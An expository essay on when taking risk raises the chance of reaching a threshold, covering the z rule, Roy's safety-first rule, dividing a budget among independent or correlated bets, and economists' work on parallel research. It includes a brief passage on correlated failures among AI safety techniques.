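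Lim and colleagues compare a variable food source with a steady one. Just below the requirement, the variable source raises the bird's chance of survival from 0 to nearly one half, but the gain shrinks towards 0 as the average falls. They use this to explain why animals often don't follow the rule. Of 35 studies that manipulated energy budgets, only 10 supported it. If most of the animals were far from the threshold, natural selection would have favoured neither choice strongly. This may be right, but it makes the rule harder to refute, because any choice by a bird far from the threshold is then consistent with it. The formula for the chance of survival holds whether or not animals maximise that chance, which is the question these studies bear on.

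### Above the threshold

If the average is above the threshold, z is positive and a wider spread lowers the chance of reaching the threshold. With an average of 120, raising the standard deviation from 20 to 40 lowers z from 1 to 0.5 and the chance of reaching 100 from 84% to 69%. A plan with a lower average can then be better if its spread is narrow enough. For example, a plan with an average of 110 and a standard deviation of 5 reaches 100 about 98% of the time. If the average is exactly 100, the chance is one half whatever the standard deviation.

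Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, applied the rule to sport, where the threshold is the opponent's score. Both scores vary, so z becomes the expected lead divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the scores. In his basketball example, a team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, and its opponent makes 55% of its two-pointers. Switching from twos to threes lowers the team's expected score by 10% and raises its variance by 90%. Skinner finds that the switch improves the team's chance of winning once it trails by more than about 0.39 points for each possession it has left.

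With 20 possessions left, that is a deficit of about 8 points. If the team trails by 10, the formula gives it a 2.9% chance with twos and 3.3% with threes, so choosing threes helps very little. If the scores are level, the team is still the underdog because its opponent shoots better, but switching to threes would lower its chance from about 38% to 30%. An underdog should take a risk only if it lowers the team's average by less than the exchange rate allows, and that rate is low near the threshold.

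By contrast, a conservative strategy can improve a favourite's chance of winning even if it lowers the expected score (*Optimal Strategy in Basketball*, 2015). Skinner gives the example of deliberately fouling a player who makes 55% of free throws, on a team that makes 50% of its two-point shots. Two free throws give the opponents 1.1 points on average instead of 1, but with about half the variance. If the fouling team makes 55% of its own two-pointers, then under the formula it should foul once its lead exceeds about 0.63 points per remaining possession.

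A second, higher threshold can make risk worthwhile again. Lim and colleagues discuss a bird that needs a reserve of 1 to survive and 3 to breed. With a guaranteed reserve of 2.9, it will survive but can't breed. If its reserve instead varies around an average of 2.9 with a standard deviation of 1, its chance of surviving falls to 97%, but its chance of having enough to breed rises from 0 to 46%. If the two goals count equally, the average of the two chances rises from 50% to 72%.

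### Roy's safety-first rule

Finance has had a cautious version of the z rule since 1952, when the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors should minimise the chance of a disastrous return. Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, sets out the reasoning. Chebyshev's inequality states that a result lies k or more standard deviations from its average with probability at most 1/k². Suppose that the average return is above the disastrous level d. Then k = (average − d)/standard deviation gives

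P(X ≤ d) ≤ (standard deviation / (average − d))².

The investor makes this bound as small as possible by maximising (average − d)/standard deviation, which is z with d as the threshold. The bound is loose. At z = 2 it allows a 25% chance of disaster, while the chance for normal returns is 2.3%. But for normal returns, a higher z always means a lower chance of disaster. Investors now call the ratio the Sharpe ratio, after William Sharpe, who used it in 1966 to compare mutual funds.

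Roy wrote that a man seeking advice "will not be grateful for the suggestion that he maximise expected utility". But as Pav suggests in a footnote, Roy's own rule maximises expected utility when the payoff function is a step at d.

The rule is cautious only because Roy required the average to be at or above the disastrous level. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, studied what happens when investors who trade continuously drop that requirement, which they say is common. The problem either becomes trivial or turns into one of reaching a target, where the solution is to trade with heavy borrowing. This happens because z changes sign when the average is below d, so taking more risk reduces the chance of disaster.

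Pav notes that the Sharpe ratio favours volatility when it is negative, and treats this as a defect. He is right for investors who care how far they fall below d, but favouring volatility is correct for someone who really has a step payoff.

The rule also gives little guidance when d is very low. Jansen (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, notes that the choice becomes degenerate if d is below the return on a riskless asset. Holding only that asset reduces the chance of disaster to 0, so the rule gives no reason to seek a higher return.

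### How much depends on the shape of the distribution

The z rule is only an approximation for a team whose results can't fall below a floor. If the floor is 0, for example, the rule still gives the plan with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 40 about a one in ten chance of ending below it. The rule also assumes that all plans have the same shape of distribution and differ only in average and standard deviation.

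MacIver's blog post *The virtue of high variance approaches* (2014) considers several people who work independently on the same problem and keep only the best result. If each result is normally distributed, the expected best of n results is the average plus the standard deviation multiplied by a number that grows with n. That number exceeds 1 from n = 4 onwards, so a group of four or more gains more from an extra unit of standard deviation than from an extra unit of average.

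MacIver's *Another take on high variance strategies* treats reaching a threshold separately from maximizing the expected best result. For a threshold, an extra unit of standard deviation beats an extra unit of average only if the threshold is more than one standard deviation above the average, which is when the exchange rate exceeds 1. This condition doesn't depend on the number of people, because whatever raises one person's chance of success also raises the chance that at least one of them succeeds. (MacIver's formula gives the chance that all of them succeed, but correcting it leaves the condition unchanged.) With ten independent attempts, the three plans in the table above succeed at least once with probabilities of 21%, 50% and 67%, in the same order as before.

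MacIver then found a distribution for which the result about the best of n fails. In *Relaxing some assumptions from the "high variance strategies" post*, each person's result is either one standard deviation above the average or one below it, with equal chances. The expected best of n results is then the average plus (1 − 2^(1−n)) standard deviations. The multiplier is 0.875 for four people and 0.998 for ten, and it never reaches 1 because nobody can do better than one standard deviation above the average. An extra unit of average therefore always raises the expected best result by more than an extra unit of standard deviation does. MacIver shows that the reverse holds in a large enough group if each person has some fixed chance of beating the average by one standard deviation plus a set margin.

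With a threshold, a gamble that raises z may not raise the chance of success, as the same two-point distribution shows. Suppose a team needs 100 points, has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, and can give up 30 points of average for 20 more points of standard deviation. This trade raises z from −2 to −1.75. If results are normal, the chance of reaching 100 rises from 2.3% to 4.0%. With the two-point distribution, the possible results change from 40 and 80 to −10 and 70, so the chance stays at 0 and the better result is further from the threshold. Raising z doesn't help here until it reaches −1, when the better result is exactly 100 and the chance jumps to one half.

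A gamble with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 can therefore have a success probability of zero. The highest probability it can have is 20%, which it reaches if it ends at 100 with probability 0.2 and at 50 with probability 0.8. In general, if the average is below the threshold, the chance of success is at most 1/(1 + z²). This is Cantelli's inequality, which follows from applying Markov's inequality to (X − average + c)², with c equal to the variance divided by (t − average). The table compares this limit with the normal case and with the best fair gamble when the floor is 0.

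| Average and standard deviation | Chance if results are normal | Highest chance with this average and standard deviation | Highest chance with this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 20 | 2.3% | 20% | 60% |
| 70 and 20 | 6.7% | 31% | 70% |
| 50 and 40 | 10.6% | 39% | 50% |

The plan with an average of 50 is the best of the three if the team has to accept each plan's standard deviation, but the worst if the team can turn each average into the best fair gamble. From an average of 60, the gamble that reaches the 60% limit has a standard deviation of about 49, and with a floor of 0, increasing the standard deviation further doesn't help.

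Ranking plans by z can also go wrong when their outcome distributions have different shapes. Pav describes an investment with an average return of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01, then adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bonus of 0.25. The bonus can only help the investor, but it lowers the Sharpe ratio from 0.1 to 0.0995 because it raises the standard deviation proportionally more than the average.

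The normal formula can be far off for long shots. Skinner considers an American football team that needs 50 yards in five plays and can choose between a 10-yard pass that works 25% of the time and a 50-yard pass that works 2% of the time. Five long passes have an average of 5 yards and a standard deviation of about 16, so the normal formula gives a 0.2% chance of success. The true chance is 9.6%, because one completed pass is enough. This is close to Markov's ceiling of 10% for an average of 5 yards, because the total is almost always 0 or 50. Skinner warns that the normal formula is unreliable for the long pass for this reason, and calculates the exact chances instead. Five short passes have a higher average, 12.5 yards, but all five have to work, which happens about once in a thousand attempts.

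The normal formula works better when a result is the sum of many independent parts. Pav gives a correction to it for skewness, the degree to which one tail is longer than the other. For a given average and standard deviation, a longer upper tail raises the chance of success if the threshold is more than one standard deviation from the average, and lowers it if the threshold is closer. A team far below its threshold should therefore prefer plans with a small chance of a very good result. A team only slightly below it does better with a plan that usually ends a little above its average and occasionally fails badly.

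## How to divide a fixed budget among independent bets

Investors can usually choose only how much money to put into ventures whose odds are already fixed. Few can arrange a gamble that leaves them with either exactly 0 or exactly the threshold. *Optimizing stakes in simultaneous bets* (Fokkink, Meester and Pelekis, 2023) studies the choice of stakes for an investor who places them all at once on ventures that succeed or fail independently.

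The investor divides a budget of 1 into stakes c₁, c₂ and so on, which add up to 1. Each venture succeeds with probability p. A success returns the full value of its stake and a failure returns nothing, so

total = c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + …,

where each X is 1 if that venture succeeds and 0 if it fails. The investor wants the stakes that give the best chance of a total of at least t.

The total is 1 if every venture succeeds. Suppose a fund has $100 million and must return $300 million, and each successful start-up returns ten times the investment. If all its start-ups succeeded, the fund would have $1 billion, so t is 300/1,000, or 0.3.

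The total averages p however the investor divides the budget, so by Markov's inequality the chance of success is at most p/t. The division affects only the spread, and a single stake gives the widest one. The total is a weighted average of the X's, so for any convex payoff g, g(total) is at most c₁g(X₁) + c₂g(X₂) + …. Averaging both sides gives

E[g(total)] ≤ E[g(X₁)].

An investor with a kinked payoff therefore can't do better than putting the whole budget into one venture. With a step payoff, doing so can be the best division or the worst, depending on the threshold t.

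### Thresholds below and above the average

With n equal stakes, the variance of the total is p(1 − p)/n, so by the law of large numbers the total settles near p as n grows. Enough small stakes therefore make success almost certain if t is below p and failure almost certain if t is above p. In the second case, the investor needs a few large stakes to have a reasonable chance.

The table gives the chance of success when each venture succeeds with probability 0.3.

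| Number of equal stakes | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.348 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.617 | 0.150 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.886 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

At t = 0.5, the chance of reaching the threshold is at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and splitting the budget into two halves comes closest to that ceiling. Two halves waste points only when both ventures succeed, so the average excess is 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045 and the chance of reaching the threshold is (0.3 − 0.045)/0.5 = 0.51. A single stake overshoots by 0.5 every time it succeeds. Ten tenths almost never overshoot by much, but totals that fall short of the threshold account for 0.219 of the investor's average result of 0.3, or nearly three quarters.

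If the budget is split equally between two bets, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the chance of reaching it from 0.51 to 0.09, because both bets must now succeed. Putting the whole budget on one bet still succeeds with probability 0.3 and becomes the best choice.

At t = 0.25, the chance of reaching the target approaches 1 as the number of stakes grows, but it sometimes falls along the way. The investor needs one success with four stakes but three with ten. The smallest number of equal stakes that gives a better chance than four is 20, so an investor who can manage only a dozen ventures should choose four.

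The highest achievable chance of reaching the target t drops abruptly at t = p. With p = 0.3, an investor can make the chance of reaching 0.299 as close to 1 as desired, although getting it to 99% takes more than a million equal stakes. The chance of reaching 0.3 never exceeds about 0.74, and three equal stakes give a chance of 0.657. Fokkink and colleagues derived a limit of this kind from partial results on a conjecture by Uriel Feige about sums of independent variables. Ling (2026) proved the full conjecture in *On Samuels' Conjecture*. With that proof, Fokkink and colleagues' argument gives a limit of 1 − (1 − p)/e, where e is about 2.718.

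Milojević and Sudakov (2026), in *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean*, conjecture that no division does worse than a single stake when t = p and p is at most 1/3. An earlier argument proves that bound when p = 1/n for some whole number n ≥ 2, and Milojević and Sudakov's method proves it for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They also show that the bound is false for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. With p = 0.4, for example, three equal stakes reach 0.4 with probability 0.352, while a single stake does so with probability 0.4.

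### Csóka's conjecture

The table covers only equal stakes, but the investor could mix large and small ones. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the investor might put half the budget into one venture and a quarter into each of two others. The large venture succeeds with probability 0.3, and if it fails, both small ones must succeed, so the chance of reaching the threshold is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.363. Splitting the budget equally between two ventures gives a higher chance, 0.51.

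Endre Csóka conjectured in *Limit theory of discrete mathematics problems* (2015) that when t is at least p, some equal division is always at least as good as every unequal one. If he is right, the investor only needs to find the best number of stakes. The investor can rule out most numbers because an extra stake helps whenever it doesn't raise the number of successes required. At t = 0.5, for instance, three stakes and four stakes both require two successes, so four are better.

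In 1693, Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which is most likely: at least one six with 6 dice, at least two with 12, or at least three with 18. This is the investor's problem with p and t both equal to 1/6. The chances are 0.665, 0.619 and 0.597. Chaundy and Bullard proved in 1960 that they keep falling as the number of dice and the required number of sixes grow in proportion, and that the same happens for fair dice with any other number of sides above 1.

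Csóka's numerical results suggest that the best number of stakes is usually the largest for which each stake can reach the threshold alone. That number, k, is 1/t rounded down. Fokkink and colleagues call this division bold play, and it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

They prove that bold play beats or equals every other division, equal or unequal, in several ranges.

If p is at most 1/2 and t is above 1/2, staking the whole budget on one venture is best. The case p = 1/4 has a short proof, using a device that Fokkink and colleagues apply elsewhere in their paper. Suppose each venture draws a card from its own full pack and succeeds if the card is a heart. The total stakes on the four suits add up to 1, so at most one suit can hold more than half. By symmetry, hearts is that suit with probability at most 1/4, so no division of the budget can beat a single stake, which succeeds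 with probability 1/4.

For other values of p up to 1/2, the proof uses a 1986 theorem by Fishburn and colleagues. If t is above 1/2, any two sets of ventures that can each reach the threshold must have a venture in common, since otherwise their stakes would add up to more than 1. The theorem implies that, under this restriction, the chance of success is highest when it depends on a single venture.

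If t is exactly 1/2 and p is at most 1/2, two equal stakes of 1/2 are best. In any division, the largest stake succeeds with probability p, and at best its success is enough to reach the target. If it fails, the other stakes must return 1/2, which is more than half of their combined value. By the previous result, they do so with probability at most p. The chance of success is therefore at most p + (1 − p)p, which two equal stakes achieve. For p = 0.3, the highest possible chance is 0.51 at t = 0.5 and 0.3 at t = 0.6.

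For lower thresholds, Fokkink and colleagues prove that k equal stakes are best if t is above 1/(k + 1) but at most 1/k, and p is below 1/(2k + 1). This covers the fund that must triple its money if each start-up succeeds with probability 0.1. Here t is 0.3, so k is 3, and 0.1 is below 1/7. The best chance is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, from three start-ups with a third of the money each. Backing one start-up gives 0.1, and backing ten, of which three must then succeed, gives 0.07. (Real start-ups don't all return the same multiple, so an actual fund would need to know how its returns are distributed.)

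Bold play is not always best. If p and t are both 2/3, a single stake succeeds with probability 2/3, or 18/27. With three equal stakes, the investor needs at least two successes, which happens with probability 3 × (4/9) × (1/3) + 8/27 = 20/27. Fokkink and colleagues prove that no division does better. Because the three stakes are equal, the example is consistent with Csóka's conjecture.

Three stakes do better than one here because each venture is more likely to succeed than to fail. At least two of the three succeed with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is greater than p when p is between 1/2 and 1. A single stake is therefore never best if p is above 1/2 and t is between p and 2/3. But if t rises slightly above 2/3 while p stays at 2/3, all three ventures must succeed, the chance of reaching the threshold falls to 8/27, and a single stake is best again.

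The conjecture still appears to be open in general. Milojević and Sudakov cite Csóka as well as Fokkink and colleagues, and report neither a proof nor a counterexample. In one unproved case, p = 0.3 and t = 0.4, splitting the budget into two halves gives a 0.51 chance of reaching the threshold. No other equal division does as well, but the existing proofs don't rule out a better unequal division.

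### When the investor can also choose the odds

Other results from 2026 concern bets whose riskiness the investor can choose. Suppose ten project teams have 10 points each and need a combined total slightly above 100. They can't pool their points, but each team can independently take any fair gamble that can't leave it below 0. Because the gambles are fair, the combined total still averages 100.

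S. M. Samuels conjectured the answer to this problem in 1966, and Ling proved it. When every team has the same average, only two plans can be best. In one, nine teams keep their 10 points and the tenth gambles on making up the whole shortfall. In the other, all ten take long shots, any one of which would reach the threshold alone if it succeeded.

*A Proof of the Erdős Matching Conjecture for Large Matchings* (Chi, Sun and Wang, 2026) solves the version in which all the bets must have the same distribution. This requirement rules out the plan with nine safe teams. Instead, each of the ten teams gambles on exactly one tenth of the threshold, so all ten must succeed for the total to reach it. The table compares the three plans.

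| Threshold | Nine safe teams, one gamble | Ten long shots, one success enough | Ten gambles, all must succeed | Markov's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 105 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 120 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

For a threshold of 102, the gambling team has 10 points and needs 12, so it succeeds with probability 10/12. For a threshold of 120, it needs 30, and its chance drops to 1/3. If all ten teams instead take long shots that pay 120, each succeeds with probability 1/12, and at least one succeeds with probability 0.58. One team gambling is therefore enough when the total is only just short, but a larger shortfall gives every team a reason to take a long shot.

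If the teams could pool their 100 points in one gamble on 120, they would succeed with probability 0.83. Separate gambles do worse because two or more sometimes succeed together, and the extra successes are wasted.

### When one success is enough

So far, a success has been worth only as much as its stake. In many projects a single success achieves the whole goal. A company that needs one working design gains nothing from a second, and a design that cost a tenth of the budget is as good as one that cost all of it. If n projects each have enough money and each succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

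chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Linked projects would need a different calculation.

An investor's chance of reaching a goal with ten independent ventures depends on how many must succeed. If each venture succeeds with probability 0.3, the probability of at least one success is 0.972. It falls to 0.851 for at least two, 0.617 for at least three, and 0.150 for at least five. The investor needs at least five when the budget is divided equally among the ten ventures, their results add up, and the threshold is 0.5.

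Treating either problem like the other can greatly lower the chance of success. An investor whose results must add up to at least 0.6 should put everything into one venture, because spreading the money across ten lowers the chance from 0.3 to 0.047. A company that needs only one working design and can afford ten attempts should make all ten, because putting everything into one would lower its chance from 0.972 to 0.3.

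When one success is enough, it makes sense to choose risky projects and to diversify across them. Suppose each of ten projects has a safe version, which always ends at 60, and a risky version, which reaches 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise ends at 0. A project succeeds only if it reaches 100 by itself. Ten safe projects never produce a success, although their average result is twice as high. One risky project succeeds with probability 0.3, but ten independent ones produce at least one success with probability 0.972.

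The need for risk is therefore a reason to choose the risky version of each project, but not to bet on only one project. If the risky and safer versions cost the same, the number of projects doesn't affect which version to choose, as MacIver's threshold calculation showed.

Each additional project helps less than the one before it, because it matters only if all the others fail. With p = 0.3, the first project adds 0.3 to the chance of success, the second adds 0.21, the fifth adds 0.072 and the tenth adds 0.012. The added chance shrinks much more slowly when each project is a long shot. With p = 0.01, the tenth project still adds 0.009, though ten projects together have only a 0.096 chance of producing at least one success.

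### The minimum workable stake

A project usually needs some minimum amount of money to have any chance, which limits how many are worth starting, even though the formula might suggest starting as many as possible. Suppose a project succeeds with probability p if it gets at least a share m of the budget, and fails otherwise. The budget then supports at most 1/m projects, rounded down. If m is 0.1 and p is 0.3, the probability that at least one of ten equally funded projects succeeds is 0.972. Dividing the same budget equally among eleven gives each less than 0.1 of it, and the probability drops to 0.

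Bold play has the same form. When the results are added together, a bet needs a stake of at least t to reach the threshold alone, so the investor can place at most 1/t such bets.

To reach a chance of success q, the investor needs at least

n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

projects, rounded up. The table shows how quickly this number grows as the projects become less likely to succeed.

| Chance of each project | Projects needed for a 50% chance | Projects needed for a 90% chance |
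|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 |

If independent projects each have a 5% chance of success, a portfolio needs 45 of them for a 90% chance of at least one success. The budget can cover that many only if each project needs no more than 1/45 of it, or about 2.2%. If each needs at least 10%, the budget covers at most ten projects, and the chance of at least one success is at most 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Anyone who argues for many long shots should state the minimum stake as well as the odds.

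When projects differ in cost, a single project's chance of success is a poor guide to which kind to fund. Suppose a cheap project costs 5% of the budget and succeeds with probability 0.05, while an expensive one costs 40% and succeeds with probability 0.3. The budget covers either 20 cheap projects, with a 0.64 chance that at least one succeeds, or two expensive ones, with a 0.51 chance.

More money often improves a project's odds even beyond the minimum it needs. If an investor has two projects, each with chance p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)². Merging their budgets into one project is worthwhile if that project would have a higher chance. For two projects with a chance of 0.1 each, the probability of at least one success is 0.19. If doubling the money doubled a project's chance to 0.2, one project would be slightly better than two, because two projects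 sometimes both succeed when only one success is needed. If it raised the chance only to 0.15, the investor should keep both. Diversification is therefore better only when returns within each project diminish enough to outweigh the waste from double successes.

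## What changes when bets are linked or the budget can grow

Ten independent projects with a 0.3 chance each have a 0.97 chance of producing at least one success. But projects often fail for the same reason, and then the chance of at least one success also depends on how their outcomes are linked. Suppose five approaches to a problem each have a 0.2 chance of solving it, and one solution is enough. If the approaches are independent, the chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. If they all succeed or all fail together, four of them are redundant and the chance is 0.2. If exactly one of the five will work and nobody knows which, trying all five is certain to succeed.

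### Common causes

Most sets of approaches lie somewhere between these cases. Suppose the problem is tractable with probability 0.4. If it is, each approach works half the time, independently of the others, and if it isn't, none of them works. Each approach still has a 0.2 chance, but the chance that at least one of the five works is now

0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.39.

Going from one approach to five adds 0.47 to the chance of success if the approaches are independent, but only 0.19 if they share this premise. Adding more approaches that share it can never raise the chance of success above 0.4, the probability that the premise is true.

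An approach that doesn't need the premise can therefore add more to the overall chance of success than one that needs it but is more likely to work. A sixth approach that needs the premise, with a 0.2 chance of working by itself, would add about 0.006. An unrelated approach with a chance of only 0.02 would add twice as much, because it could still work if the usual methods couldn't solve the problem.

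For two approaches with the same chance p, one further number is enough. Their correlation r is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)² − r × p(1 − p).

With three or more approaches, the correlation between each pair is not enough to determine the chance of at least one success. In the tractability example, every pair has a correlation of 0.375 and that chance is 0.39. If all five approaches instead copy a single result with probability 0.375 and are independent otherwise, each approach still has a 0.2 chance of success and every pair still has a correlation of 0.375, but the chance of at least one success is 0.50. It is therefore better to ask what would make all the approaches fail together than to ask for an average correlation.

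Many drugs act on the same biological target, such as a particular protein. The target is a common cause that researchers can observe, and if it turns out to be irrelevant to the disease, all of those drugs are likely to fail. In *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, Conter and Ion (2025) counted 47,546 drugs aimed at 3,464 targets, an average of 13.7 per target. They found that a drug was more likely to be approved if other drugs with the same target had been.

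Conter and Ion also drew random portfolios from past projects. A single drug failed to win approval 79% of the time, but a portfolio of 20 produced no approvals less than 1% of the time. This is about what we would expect if the drugs succeeded or failed independently (0.79²⁰ ≈ 0.009), probably because 20 drugs drawn at random rarely share a target. When they instead picked targets at random and included every drug aimed at each one, the portfolios had a worse ratio of average return to risk in every year they studied.

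The same arithmetic applies to safeguards, where one working layer is enough to prevent an accident. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques for making AI systems safe, each of which fails with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Even a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten would be a hundred million times the chance of all ten failing independently.

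Dung and Mai then judged seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods shared almost all their weaknesses, and six of the seven were vulnerable if a system generalised from its safety training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai call these judgements exploratory, and conclude that research should often favour a technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses.

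### When several successes are needed

Positive correlation between bets lowers the chance of reaching the goal when one success is enough, but can raise it when several bets must succeed. The table gives the chance of reaching each number of successes with the five approaches.

| Link between the five approaches | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
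| Exactly one must work | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.672 | 0.263 | 0.058 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| Shared premise | 0.388 | 0.325 | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.013 |
| Perfectly linked | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The average number of successes is 1 in every row. Links change only how the successes cluster, and a team that needs two or more is more likely to get them when the bets share a premise than when they are independent.

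The same reversal occurs when an investor's results are added together to meet a threshold. Take two stakes of half the budget each, with p = 0.3 and a threshold of 0.6, so that both must succeed. The probability of this is 0.09 if the stakes are independent and 0.30 if they are perfectly linked. Linking them moves half of the 0.42 probability of exactly one success to two successes and half to none. This mean-preserving spread raises the chance of meeting the threshold if the threshold lies above the middle result of 0.5. If the threshold is 0.5 or a little below, the same link lowers that chance from 0.51 to 0.30. Fokkink and colleagues' results on dividing a budget all assume independence. With perfectly linked bets, every division does exactly as well as a single stake.

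Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, found the reversal in a simulated fund with 40 start-ups, each with a 4% chance of exceptional success. Linking start-ups in the same sector raised the chance of no successes from 19.6% to 32.4%, but also raised the chance of three or more from 21.5% to 23.1%. Links also meant that choosing better start-ups gave less protection against having no successes. Doubling each start-up's chance from 2% to 4% cut the chance of no successes from 44.5% to 19.6% when start-ups were independent, but only from 54.6% to 33.4% in the full model, which also links start-ups by region and type of founder. The size of these effects is uncertain because Sakamoto and colleagues took the average correlation, 0.12, from work on bank loans and estimated the links between groups from share prices.

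Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Picking Winners*, tried to estimate the links from 9,255 actual deals and reached a similar conclusion, but their evidence for the links is weak. In their sample, 32.5% of deals with experienced founders succeeded. Both deals in a randomly chosen pair succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with about 10.5% if the deals were independent. The pairs look correlated only because the model gives these deals an average success rate of 17.3%, at which two independent deals would both succeed 3% of the time. Whatever the true correlation was, the share of pairs from one set of past results in which both deals succeed will be close to the square of the success rate.

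### Economists on parallel research

Economists have studied since the 1950s whether several teams should work on the same problem at once. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended this approach to the US Air Force for cases where the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through an example from Nelson's 1961 article. A prototype aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months to test. With probability 0.4, the design turns out to be good and needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the average total is $90 million and 58 months. With two, the developer can continue with the better one, and the averages fall to $88 million and 50.8 months, even with the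 cost of the second prototype included.

That result depends on the two prototypes' outcomes being independent. If they always turned out alike, the second prototype would add $10 million to the cost and save no time.

The atomic bomb project is Scherer's most famous case of parallel research. US authorities initially backed five methods of producing fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941 but proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its plant in November 1942. Backing different methods protected the project against this kind of failure, but not against a flaw in their shared premise that enough fissionable material would make a working bomb.

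In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) proved that, under certain symmetry conditions, two competing research teams choose projects that are more highly correlated than is best for society. In their model, society benefits only from the better of the two results, while each team cares about being the winner. If a team moves away from its rival's approach, the rival becomes more likely to succeed when the team fails. This benefits society, but the team gains nothing from it.

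Suppose a solution is worth 100, and two successful teams split the prize. One team works on a popular approach with a 0.3 chance of success. If the second team copies it, so that they succeed or fail together, each can expect 15. If the second team instead tries an independent approach with a 0.15 chance, it can expect only 0.15 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50) = 12.75, so it copies. The chance that anyone finds a solution is then 0.3 instead of 0.405.

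The bias arises only if the less popular approach is more expensive or less likely to work. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that if a team could reduce the correlation for free, both it and society would gain. This fits the finding in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) that neither firms nor society have any preference for correlation as such.

Dasgupta and Maskin also proved that competing teams often take too much risk, even though society gains from risk when only the best result counts. In their example, one firm's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5, and its rival can choose the same range or the wider range from 3 to 6. Choosing the wider range raises the average of the better result by 0.22 and the rival's expected winnings by 0.28, of which 0.06 comes from the first firm. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25,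 the rival would still choose it and society would lose. The proof requires that very good results are not too rare.

Dasgupta and Maskin note that in basic research sometimes only one approach is right, which makes the approaches negatively correlated. *The road not taken* models competition between firms in this situation, with every approach equally likely to be right. Firms prefer the cheap approaches, but these attract more competitors, which pushes some firms towards expensive ones. With five equally likely approaches, three teams find the answer with probability 0.6 if they all try different ones and 0.2 if they all try the same one. These figures assume that one of the five is right. If the chance of that is only 0.7, trying all five succeeds with probability 0.7.

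### Borrowing and the floor

The team's ceiling of 0.6 for reaching 100 points holds only if it can't lose more than the 60 it has. If its result can fall to L points below zero, the best fair gamble ends at either 100 or −L, and it succeeds with probability

(60 + L) / (100 + L).

| Lowest possible result | Chance of success | Average loss below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| −100 | 0.80 | 20 |
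| −300 | 0.90 | 30 |
| −900 | 0.96 | 36 |

The last column averages over both successes and failures. Each point in that column adds one percentage point to the chance of success, so the improvement comes entirely from losses that the team's own 60 points don't cover.

Somebody has to bear those losses, such as a lender who advances the team 300 points without interest and can collect only what the team has left. Suppose the team stakes all 360 points on a gamble that leaves it with 400 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. If it wins, it repays the 300 and keeps the 100 it needs. If it loses, the lender loses 300. Since this happens with probability 0.1, the lender's average loss is 30 points.

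A lender who understood the plan would demand 500 points back. The team would then need 600 to repay the loan and keep 100, and a fair gamble from 360 reaches 600 with probability 0.6. The lender breaks even, since 0.6 × 500 = 300, and the team's chance is the same as it was without the loan. A team that can already take any fair gamble gains nothing from a fairly priced loan of any size, so if borrowing does raise its chance, somebody is subsidising the gamble, perhaps without knowing it.

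If the team itself has to repay the debt later, ending at −300 is worse for it than ending at 0, so its failures are no longer all equally bad.

### Raising money openly

Fairly priced finance can still help when the available projects are better than fair or too large for one team to fund. *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, by Lo and Siah, simulates a fund that develops drugs for rare diseases. The fund raises $275 million from shareholders and $300 million from bondholders, enough for 23 early-stage projects. Shareholders take the first losses, followed by junior bondholders, who receive 8% interest, and then senior bondholders, who receive 5%. In one version, a third party such as a government agency or a foundation guarantees up to $100 million of the debt. Everyone who might lose money knows and has agreed to the order in which losses fall.

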